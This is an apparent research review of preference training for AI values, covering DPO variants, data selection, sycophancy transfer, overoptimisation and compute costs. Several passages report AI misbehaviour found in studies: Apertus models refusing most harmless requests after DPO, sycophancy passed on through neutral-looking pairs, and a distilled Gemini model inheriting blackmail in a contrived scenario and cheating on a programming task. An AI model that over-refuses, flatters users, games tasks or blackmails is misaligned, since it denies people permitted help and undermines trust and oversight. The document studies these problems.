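The first Apertus models, also 8B and 70B, received preference training that was explicitly about values. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, based on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The topics covered include preventing harm, resolving conflicts between values and keeping humans in control. The article on human control also forbids the system from developing or expressing interests of its own, including self-preservation.

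The researchers recruited 163 Swiss residents and asked how far chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check, 97% of the answers that took a side were in favour. The lowest figure, 93%, was for the article on educating people without giving licensed professional advice. This is reassuring, but few people would object to a chatbot being clear, accurate and courteous. They would probably agree much less on how these principles apply to a question about immigration.

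For controversial prompts, several models wrote responses in the voices of different personas, including one based on the charter. Qwen3 32B then read the charter, rated each response from 1 to 9, and compared the five best in pairs. To test this judge, the researchers had a model make a good response progressively worse and checked whether the judge could put the versions in the right order. This is easier than telling a balanced response from a subtly partisan one.

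The training algorithm was a relative of DPO called quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). It uses a score for each response instead of a comparison between two. The score is converted to a quantile reward $R_q$, the share of ten responses from the reference model that score no higher. The loss for one response is

$$\left(R_q-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2,\qquad Z=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

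Unlike DPO's $Z(x)$, this $Z$ is easy to calculate, because quantiles have a known distribution whatever the original scores were. The loss is zero when the response's log-probability has changed by the target amount. With a beta of 0.03, roughly the average in Apertus after length normalisation, a response that scores at least as high as all ten others should gain about 3.5 in log-probability, and one that scores at least as high as only five should lose about 13. If training overshoots either target, the loss pushes the log-probability back towards it. DPO has no such stopping point when the labels are perfectly consistent.

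Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tested DPO, which did about as well as QRPO at 8B but worse at 70B, so they used QRPO for both sizes. They apparently compared general performance, not adherence to the charter. QRPO's fixed targets may have helped to keep the larger model from changing too much, but the experiment does not isolate the reason for its advantage. Here again, a trial at 8B would not have revealed the difference at 70B.

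### Why the charter scores rose

The successor models make it possible to see how charter scores changed at each stage of training. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), an outside study of Apertus 1.5, describes the score as a win rate that corrects for the length of the responses. Xu, Turki and colleagues report these results:

| After this stage | 8B | 70B |
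|---|---|---|
| SFT | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 50.9 |
| DPO | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Charter training | 66.7 | Not in the released model |

DPO produced the largest gain at both sizes, 22.5 points at 8B and 21.3 at 70B. The judge for the DPO pairs was not given the charter. It scored general quality, and in the online stage only helpfulness, so the similar gains are not clear evidence that value training carries over to the larger model.

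The most likely explanation is that the charter score also partly measures quality. The first two articles of the 2025 charter call for useful responses and sound reasoning, so a better assistant should score higher whatever its values. The 70B model's score rose by 9 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, which supports this explanation because that training did not teach the model about Swiss neutrality.

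Refusals may also have contributed. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* cites the developers' figures for how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Between SFT and the end of training, the refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% at 8B and from 2.9% to 67.6% at 70B, mostly during DPO. Under the charter, the model should refuse harmful requests, so a judge could reward some of these added refusals. Refusing a harmless request should count against the model, but only if the judge recognises the request as harmless.

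It is unclear why DPO had this effect. About 11% of the prompts came from safety datasets, and if the judge usually preferred refusals there, the model may have learned to refuse anything that looked similar. At both sizes, unwanted refusals increased greatly while scores on most benchmarks improved. The increase was somewhat smaller in the 70B model, but still large enough to make the model much less useful for questions near a sensitive topic.

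The last stage did train on the charter, but it used distillation instead of DPO, much as Dhoot and colleagues used distillation to train on their constitutions. Here, a judge that is given the charter writes feedback on the student's response, and this feedback is included in the teacher's prompt. This stage raised the 8B model's charter score by 9.9 points.

At 70B, the same stage seemed to damage the model's mathematics, so Xu, Turki and colleagues left it out of the release. They later traced the damage to a mismatch in how the DPO and charter stages configured the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens. With the mismatch corrected, training was stable but raised the charter score by only about 2 points. The larger model started from a higher score, so it had less room to improve, but an effect this much weaker would still not count as the result holding at 70B. The episode also shows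 that an apparent harm from value training in a large model can be caused by a configuration error.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

Evidence from closed models raises a different possibility, that preference training has little left to change. In 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

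The researchers measured how often the models made the wrong choice in alignment dilemmas, suspected that they were being tested, refused harmless requests and responded unsafely to harmful ones. They also gave the models a programming task in which they could cheat, and looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across these tests. The researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and that SFT is a good stage at which to intervene. They cautioned that this may not apply to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

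This fits with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT sets most of a small model's stances and that ordinary preference data then changes them little. It also suggests that preference training may not be the most effective stage for shifting a large model's values.

The Gemini comparison covers all the later training stages together, and Google DeepMind does not say whether they included DPO, so it is not a test of DPO. No one trained the models on pairs with a wide value gap, either. If the later stages mostly taught Gemini to solve problems, they would not have changed its values even if DPO could have. The effect of later stages depends heavily on what they contain. The 70B Apertus 1.5 model refused harmless requests far more often after its later stages, while Gemini refused them about as often as before.

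"SFT-only" can also be misleading, because the SFT responses may come from a model that has already been through every stage of training. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the trained model inherited two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's odd behaviours. It sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Training on Olmo's original responses to the same prompts largely avoided both behaviours.

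Dropping the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date hardly reduced the confusion about dates. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's responses with Olmo's did reduce it. SFT can therefore pass on traits that the teacher acquired in its own reinforcement learning or preference training, even after developers filter out the obvious examples. These later stages may have shaped the SFT-only Gemini models indirectly, in which case the comparison would underestimate their influence.

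The difference in results between dropping and replacing responses is mildly encouraging for DPO, since a preference pair also shows the model an alternative to the unwanted behaviour. However, the researchers did not test this with preference pairs.

The recipes published by Meta, the Allen Institute and the Swiss developers do not show how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its largest models. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's best-known method for training values and an inspiration for the Swiss charter, dates from 2022, before DPO existed. It combined SFT on responses that the model had itself revised with reinforcement learning from a model's judgements. This does not establish whether Anthropic now uses DPO as well.

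## Whether data made for a small model suits a larger one

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same preference pairs to shift the values of 8B and 70B models about equally well, but the 70B model had written the responses in those pairs. The result may not hold for pairs that were written by small models or tested only on small models.

DPO measures change from each model's starting point, so the same preference pairs can affect two models differently. A gain in log-odds that would greatly change how often a model responds honestly if it began evenly split between honest and evasive responses would make little difference to one that was already honest 95% of the time.

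Whether the data suits a larger model also depends on the rejected responses. If a small model often writes evasive replies like those in the pairs, training it to make them less likely changes its behaviour. A larger model that never writes such replies has little to unlearn, and may instead learn other differences between the two texts, such as clumsier prose in the rejected one. The CHES score, which flags pairs likely to cause displacement, also depends on a model's own hidden states, so filtering with an 8B model could leave in pairs that cause displacement in a 70B model.

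### Pairs that help one model more than another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the quality of a preference pair is partly a property of the model. They start from a pair's influence, which is the product of two gradients:

$$\mathrm{IF}(d)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(d)$$

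Here $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a separate validation set. If the influence is positive, a small training step on the pair also lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$.

Researchers calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, sorted the pairs into thirds by influence, and continued training the models on each third separately. Pairs with low influence made the models worse at telling chosen from rejected responses in new pairs. With high-influence pairs, the average margin on new pairs kept growing, but the loss eventually rose because a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Only the middle third steadily improved both the average margin and the loss.

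Computing exact influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on the 1B model, so the researchers developed a substitute that took five minutes. It uses each pair's reward margin and the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures.

The table shows AlpacaEval win rates against the SFT model after DPO on all the UltraFeedback training pairs or on 52–64% of them. GPT-4 and the reward model selected pairs by how differently they scored the two responses.

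| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 | Reward model | Model's own selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 74% | 77% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66% | 68% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 67% | 64% | 67% | 71% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 76% | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 64% | 64% | 69% | 72% |

Training on pairs selected by the model itself beat training on all the pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points. The paper's larger headline gains are relative increases.

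However, pairs selected by the reward model also beat randomly selected ones for all five models, even though its scores were the same whichever model was being trained. Much of a pair's usefulness therefore seems not to depend on the model. Each model's own selection added another 2 to 6 points, but this might be because it is a better criterion, not because it is specific to the model. Llama's own selection beat training on all the pairs even with 40% of the validation labels reversed, so some of the benefit probably comes from just dropping extreme pairs.

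These results do not establish that a pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs that the method discarded still improved Llama and Qwen on AlpacaEval, with win rates of 61% and 58%, though less than the selected pairs did. The researchers also did not train one model on the pairs selected for another, which would be the direct test. Instead, they compared the selections and found more overlap within a model family than between families. This is mildly encouraging for a team that wants to use a small Pythia to select data for a larger one, but two random selections of this size would already share 52–64% of their pairs.

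Discarding extreme pairs is particularly risky in value training. A very negative margin may mean that the label is wrong, or that the model strongly favours responses that conflict with the value. If a model rarely gives traditional advice, this method might misclassify pairs that favour such advice as errors, and could remove the examples needed to teach the value.

### Responses from the model itself

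A larger model can generate new responses instead of reusing those made for a smaller model. Training on these on-policy pairs acts on responses the model itself generates. Off-policy pairs come from other models or from people, so a developer can make them once and use them many times.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that off-policy pairs are sometimes more effective than on-policy ones, depending on how far the model's alignment training has progressed. This is consistent with the 70B Apertus, which needed DPO on other models' responses before it could benefit from its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the model writes a batch of responses before training, and developers mix the resulting pairs with existing ones. This avoids running a judge throughout training.

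On-policy data has another problem when the aim is to change a model's values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a model's samples may all favour the same values. Taking more samples helps, but it also means deciding which two to use.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how the number of responses sampled per prompt affects preference training, using two Llama 3 8B models and two Mistral 7B models. The usual method is to sample about five responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest with the lowest. As the number of samples grew towards 200, performance fluctuated or fell.

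The researchers then treated the scores for each prompt as roughly normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, plus those with scores closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. Seven responses allow 21 pairings, so they trained each of the four models on 21 datasets.

The best rejected response was usually the one near $\mu-2\sigma$, not the very worst. With a chosen response near $\mu+2\sigma$, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48%, about 3 points above the usual method. When the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one, at $\mu+\sigma$, the win rate was 35%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests that these pairs are too easy and lead to overfitting.

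Xiao and colleagues' final recipe uses the worst of five responses as the rejected response and the best of a much larger sample as the chosen one. With this recipe, a larger sample did improve performance, up to a point. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rejected response's exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme.

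The rule describes positions in the model's own distribution, so a team could apply it to a 70B model even if pairs from an 8B model no longer suited it. To train for honesty, the team would score each response on how honest it is, choose one of the most honest and reject one that is clearly but not absurdly evasive. Xiao and colleagues scored general quality, and whether $\mu-2\sigma$ is also the best position for a value score or a larger model remains to be tested.

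### Learning without a stronger teacher

Small models can learn from larger ones, as the student models in Maiya and colleagues' work learned from GLM. The most capable models have no stronger teacher, so the same approach would train them to prefer a weaker model's responses over their own.

Data made for a small model may still suit a larger one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference training can improve a model even when both responses in a pair are no better than what the model already writes. Olmo 3 was trained using this method, called delta learning.

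Their simplest experiment measured the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used 5.9 on average before training.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far beyond either one. If values behave the same way, pairs in which both responses are less honest than a large model's usual ones could still make it more honest. But DPO can also go too far. It produced 81 headings, which nobody wanted, and it could likewise turn a mild preference for caution in the data into extreme caution in the model.

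In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the 8B Tülu 3 model after its SFT stage. They kept the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data but replaced the responses. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected response. They used no judge to compare them. They averaged the model's scores over 11 benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | 8B model after DPO |
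|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original data, many models and GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

Data from the small Qwen models worked as well as data whose GPT-4o labels alone had cost about $10,000. Part of this could be the 8B student learning from a stronger model, since the 3B Qwen was far better than the student at one mathematics benchmark. The Llama result on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, because the 3B Llama scored 75.7% and the student already scored 76.0%, yet DPO raised the student to 81.5%.

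A model can also supply the chosen responses itself. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels instead, and to 62.7 when they used SFT on the model's own responses. The gain is small, but the method doesn't need a larger model, so a developer could use it with the largest model in a family.

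Across all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, the 8B student's performance rose with the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses until that difference reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Chosen responses from a model much weaker than the student gave smaller gains. Strong data made for a large model can also be wrong for a small one. The student got worse when trained on the two datasets that preferred the 72B Qwen's responses to those of the 32B or the 14B. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell in these runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good responses.

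*Olmo 3* describes a similar problem. Simply replacing the models that wrote its preference data with stronger ones did not improve the data, because all the responses were now good and the pairs had too little contrast.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is just a direction in space. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the ideal direction and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Preferring the better teacher's labels moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. For a sufficiently short run, this helps if

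$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle u_0,v\rangle$$

where $u_0$ and $v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of the teachers' difference that are at right angles to the ideal. The left side is the useful signal. The right side is positive when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the right side is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

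The formula also implies that better students gain less from the same teachers. If the student's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, $1-\alpha_0^2$ falls from 0.35 to 0.024. This makes the useful signal about 14 times smaller, while the interference shrinks only about threefold for the same degree of overlap in errors. So 3B responses may not help a 70B model as much as they helped an 8B one, the largest size Geng and colleagues trained. For values, though, the ideal is a chosen direction, and a very capable model may still be far from it.

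### What two teachers pass on by accident

If the same two models write every pair, any consistent difference between them becomes part of the lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put this in a formula. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, with probability $p_c$ and the other model uses it with probability $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess which response was chosen with accuracy

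$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the rates are 90% and 40%, the accuracy is 75%. More pairs from the same two models won't reduce that accuracy. If both sides of the pairs come from a varied pool of models, many such differences should cancel out.

The shortcuts can be very strong. For two of the model pairs tested, a classifier given only the formatting of responses to school mathematics problems separated chosen responses from rejected ones with scores of 0.83 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

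Curci and colleagues then trained models of 1B to 8B parameters on the OLMo 2 1B preference data, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and on versions in which two models wrote all the responses. The original data raised the 1B OLMo's average score by 4.8 points, while the two-model versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Models trained on the two-model versions learned to tell preferred responses from rejected ones much more accurately, but they did not become better assistants. Using responses from nine models without a judge improved three of four trained models, though less than the judged data did.

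This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, and the reason is unclear because the student's size, the choice of teachers and the training settings all differed. They also improved a 7B OLMo 2 model by 5 points with just two teachers, so the method can work in that model family.

Formatting is fairly harmless, but two teachers can also pass on values. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers to factual questions with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The 7B Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

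Half of that model's main DPO data came from two teachers, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. Qwen3 32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A model trained on this half alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

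Yet the pairs looked neutral. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), and removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples did not solve the problem. The effect must come from many small differences that are hard to see in any one pair.

A dataset could be labelled perfectly for honesty and still make a model more sycophantic, if a sycophantic model wrote the honest responses. Having one model write both the chosen and rejected responses, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, should reduce this risk. For the same reason, a team that replaces the chosen responses with those of a larger teacher should first measure the teacher's other values.

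### How many pairs, and when to stop

It is still unclear how many pairs per value a 70B model needs. In smaller models, Poole and Jahanbakhsh needed around 137 pairs per value, while Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 to reproduce the full rise in sycophancy. The most likely reason for the difference is that the value gap is wide in the 137 pairs but barely visible in the 75,000. Improving the pairs may therefore reduce the number needed far more than any change in model size would.

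More data of the same quality does not reliably help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their five models on 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs and also on a separate set a quarter of that size. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5 points lower with the smaller set than with the larger one, Qwen3 8B scored 4 points higher, and the three Pythia models' scores differed by 3 points or less. Because the two 8B models differed in opposite directions, a model's size alone is not enough to predict how much data it needs. The best amount also depends on what is measured. Olmo 3's developers found that performance on different tasks peaked at different numbers of pairs, and the same could well be true of different values.

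Too much training can do harm even when the data is good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), before DPO existed. They used one reward model in place of human judgement and trained a second on its labels. Optimising a language model against the second reward model eventually lowered its score from the first.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of beta, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, performance roughly follows

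$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results. Performance peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the formula gives back the whole gain. A simple parabola in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

At the same beta, the 1B model drifted much further from its reference and started getting worse almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to this, but most of its runs with small betas still got worse after the first quarter of the data. The smallest model also relied most on length, a simple feature that is easy to exploit.

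These curves suggest that larger models tolerate more DPO, but they come from one family of old, small models on a single task. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' 70B model still collapsed when trained towards self-expression. Training statistics may not reveal a decline in quality, since a model's accuracy at separating the pairs under DPO had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries. A team therefore has to save checkpoints during the run and test newly written responses for both the intended value and general quality.

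### Small models as guides to data

A small model can help to choose a whole dataset or individual pairs within it, and the evidence is better for whole datasets. Curci and colleagues designed their original data for a 1B model, but it also improved six other models of 1.5B to 8B from several families. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' experiment on values, the varied dataset worked better at both 8B and 70B.

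A small model may not be worth using to score individual pairs. Once the two versions of the model are trained, Zhang, Wang and colleagues' method only has to run each pair through both, without calculating gradients. Scoring all 48,908 pairs this way with Llama 3.1 8B took a little over two hours on one H100. A larger model would take longer, but a value dataset may have only a few hundred pairs, so the team could usually score them with the model it intends to train.

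## What a larger run costs in compute and memory

A single DPO run on value-labelled data needs little compute, even on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Fitting the model into memory is harder. Much of the money goes towards repeating the run for different values, settings and models.

### Operations for one pass

When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so reading costs about 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model, calculating how the loss depends on each layer's input and on each weight. These two calculations cost about 2 operations per parameter each, which makes 6 in total for the trained model. DPO's reference model only reads the responses, which adds 2. For $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens, one pass therefore costs about

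$$C\approx(6+2)\,N\,T=8NT$$

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another (attention), which matters mainly for long texts.

Maiya and colleagues used about 6 million tokens for each combination of model and character. The table shows the formula's results for that amount of text. The times are for one processor that has as much memory as it needs and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak.

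| Model | Operations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3.8 × 10¹⁷ | 16 minutes |
| 70B | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 hours |
| 405B | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13.5 hours |

Maiya and colleagues say they stayed below 10 billion parameters because their computing resources were limited, but the number of operations is very unlikely to have prevented a single larger run.

### Why memory is the harder limit

Full training usually stores about 16 bytes for every parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. A more precise copy of the weight takes 4, and the Adam optimiser keeps two running averages of 4 bytes each. The reference model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter.

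LoRA stores 2 bytes for each frozen weight and needs the full 16 bytes per weight only for the adapter. The last column of the table below includes both, for rank-64 adapters on every layer of the Llama 3.1 models.

| Model | Full training | Reference model | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 128 GB | 16 GB | 19 GB |
| 70B | 1,120 GB | 140 GB | 153 GB |
| 405B | 6,480 GB | 810 GB | 850 GB |

An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory. Full DPO with the reference model loaded would need at least 2, 16 and 92 H100s at the three sizes, while LoRA would need at least 1, 2 and 11. Real runs need more because training also stores intermediate results for the backward pass. Software can discard some of these and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes more time.

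LoRA also removes the need for a second copy of the model. The adapter starts with no effect, so switching it off turns the trained model back into the reference model. The saving in operations is smaller. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which cuts training from 6 operations per parameter to slightly more than 4. DPO still needs 2 operations per parameter to run the reference model, so its total falls by a quarter, from 8 to about 6.

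With full training, a developer can avoid keeping the reference model loaded. The DPO loss uses only one number from it for each response, the log-probability of the whole text, so the developer can calculate these numbers once before training and store them. For 3,000 pairs, that makes 6,000 numbers. At 405B this frees 810 GB of memory, and it also saves operations if the run goes through the data more than once. It doesn't work for online DPO, which generates its responses during training.

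### Splitting a model across machines

A model too big for one processor has to be divided among several. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe Nvidia's software for doing this in *NeMo-Aligner*. They name Nemotron 4 340B among the models it supports but give no timings for it. Their largest measured run used PPO to train Llama 3.1 405B on 1,008 H100s. The only DPO run they report is on a 7B model.

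In the 405B run, the team divided each weight matrix among eight H100s and the layers into 21 consecutive groups, so 168 processors held one copy of the model. Four copies worked on different examples at the same time, which took 672 processors. Another 336 ran the critic and the reward model. To save memory on the H100s, the team kept the reference model's weights in the machines' main memory and moved them to the H100s when needed.

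Each PPO step took 165 seconds, of which generating new responses took 140 and updating the weights took less than 6. DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs skips the generation, so each step of a run this size should be far quicker. The update processed 128 responses averaging 916 tokens, which works out to roughly a fifth of the speed assumed in the table of operations.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much LoRA saved when training Llama 2 70B with SteerLM, a variant of SFT that labels responses with quality ratings. LoRA reduced the minimum number of 80 GB processors from 32 to 8 and made each processor five times as productive. Scores on a chat benchmark were similar, at 7.43 for LoRA and 7.54 for full training. The eight processors still had over four times the memory needed for the weights alone, so the minimum of 11 processors for a 405B model is probably too low.

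Developers can now leave splitting a large run across machines to a hosted service. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers one called Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on the company's own machines. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at Tinker's launch that the service allocates hardware and recovers from failures automatically. By December 2025, Tinker could train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

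Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion per token. Training appears to cost $5.61 per million tokens and reading $1.87. At those prices, DPO on 6 million tokens would cost about $45 if the reference pass is counted as reading. The same run on the newer Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, would cost about $11.

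These prices are low partly because the number of operations depends on the parameters in use, while memory depends on all of them. "Model size" can therefore mean either count. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that a mixture of experts reached about the same loss as an ordinary model whose size was the geometric mean of the parameters in use and the total. If that holds for Inkling, it is comparable to an ordinary model of about 200 billion parameters.

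### What multiplies the bill

Arora and colleagues trained eight models on 15 values and tried four settings of beta for each combination, which implies 480 runs. They report that 15 runs, one per value, took about three days on eight H100s. If that was typical, all 480 would take about 96 days on the same machine. That is about 18,400 H100-hours, or roughly $55,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The same grid on 405B models would need about 37 times as many operations and cost about $2 million.

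The three days also provide a check on the formula. The 15 sets contain about 212,000 pairs, and each run used its pairs five times. Assuming 1,000 tokens per pair and a 12B model, the formula gives about 53 H100-hours for LoRA, but the runs took 576. Padding short responses to a common length and using small batches could explain much of the difference. A realistic estimate for a new run is probably ten times the formula's figure.

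Nearly a third of the pairs were in the empathy set. Capping every set at 2,000 pairs would have left about 28,000 and reduced the training compute by more than 85%. It would also have made the values easier to compare, because they would have had much more similar amounts of training.

Evaluation compute also grows with the number of runs. At 6,360 test responses per trained model, 480 models generate about 3 million responses, and another model must then label the values in each. Generation is slow relative to the number of operations involved, because the model produces one token at a time and reads its weights from memory for each one. In a large grid of runs, testing could easily take longer than training.

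Dropping poor settings early and sharing a processor between small runs can reduce the compute and memory needed for tuning. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system for tuning and scheduling many LoRA runs together, with DPO as its example of preference training. This approach is well suited to a grid of small adapters on one frozen model, but it doesn't reduce the extra compute and memory that a larger model needs.

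### Does LoRA match full training?

LoRA comes close to full training on small datasets, although most of the evidence is from SFT and reinforcement learning rather than DPO. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two methods in SFT on models from 0.6B to 32B. Full training had an equal or lower loss on held-out data in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full training's improvement. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews stricter tests with 10 to 20 repeated runs, in which LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind full training on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

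Thinking Machines found no gap when the adapter covered all the layers, especially the large feed-forward blocks that contain most of the weights, and had enough parameters for the amount of information in the data. Its *LoRA Primer* suggests, as a very rough rule for supervised learning, at least one adapter parameter for each response token. At rank 64, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 170 million parameters, ample for Maiya and colleagues' 6 million tokens. At rank 4 it has about 10 million, which may have been too few for Arora and colleagues' empathy set, whose responses contain about 40 million tokens if they average 300 each.

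DPO may need less capacity than this rule implies. Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 matched full training in reinforcement learning, where the reward for each response carries only about one bit of information. The label on a preference pair carries at most one bit, but DPO also teaches the model other differences between the two texts. It therefore probably needs more capacity than reinforcement learning but less than the rule implies.

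The closest test with preference methods is Li's comparison on a 3B model, where results with and without LoRA differed by less than two points on school mathematics. A similar comparison for expressed values at two model sizes would be more useful than more SFT benchmarks.

LoRA and full fine-tuning could produce equal scores on the target value but different side effects. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* shows that LoRA changes the weights differently and erases less of the model's earlier knowledge. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA also shifts the probabilities of individual tokens less during instruction tuning. A small study that uses LoRA could therefore underestimate the side effects of fully fine-tuning a larger model on the same pairs.

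The saving in operations can also disappear if LoRA learns more slowly. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a 0.6B model trained with LoRA at rank 8 needed 56% more steps than full training to reach the same target, and used 0.95 times the operations. At rank 64, it needed 13% more steps and used 0.85 times the operations. These are single runs on a reasoning task, but they suggest that the main reason to use LoRA on a large model is to save memory.

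### Reusing the learning rate and beta

The best learning rate can be expected to fall as models get larger. Adam moves each weight by an amount close to the learning rate, and a wider layer adds up more of these movements, so the same rate changes its output more. In pretraining, the best rate can fall roughly in inverse proportion to width. Llama 3.1 70B is twice as wide as the 8B model, and the 405B is twice as wide again, so this would mean halving the rate at each step up. The developers of Apertus 1.5 halved their rate for online DPO at 70B, though they also doubled the batch size.

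With LoRA, the learning rate seems to need less adjustment as models grow. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for SFT stayed at about 10⁻³ from 0.6B to 32B parameters. Using that rate for every run, instead of tuning each one, raised the loss by less than 0.01. It also worked well without further tuning on mixtures of experts with 80 and 235 billion parameters. But when they tripled the rate, the larger models became unstable first. Choosing the highest rate at which a small model trains stably is therefore a serious risk with a large one.

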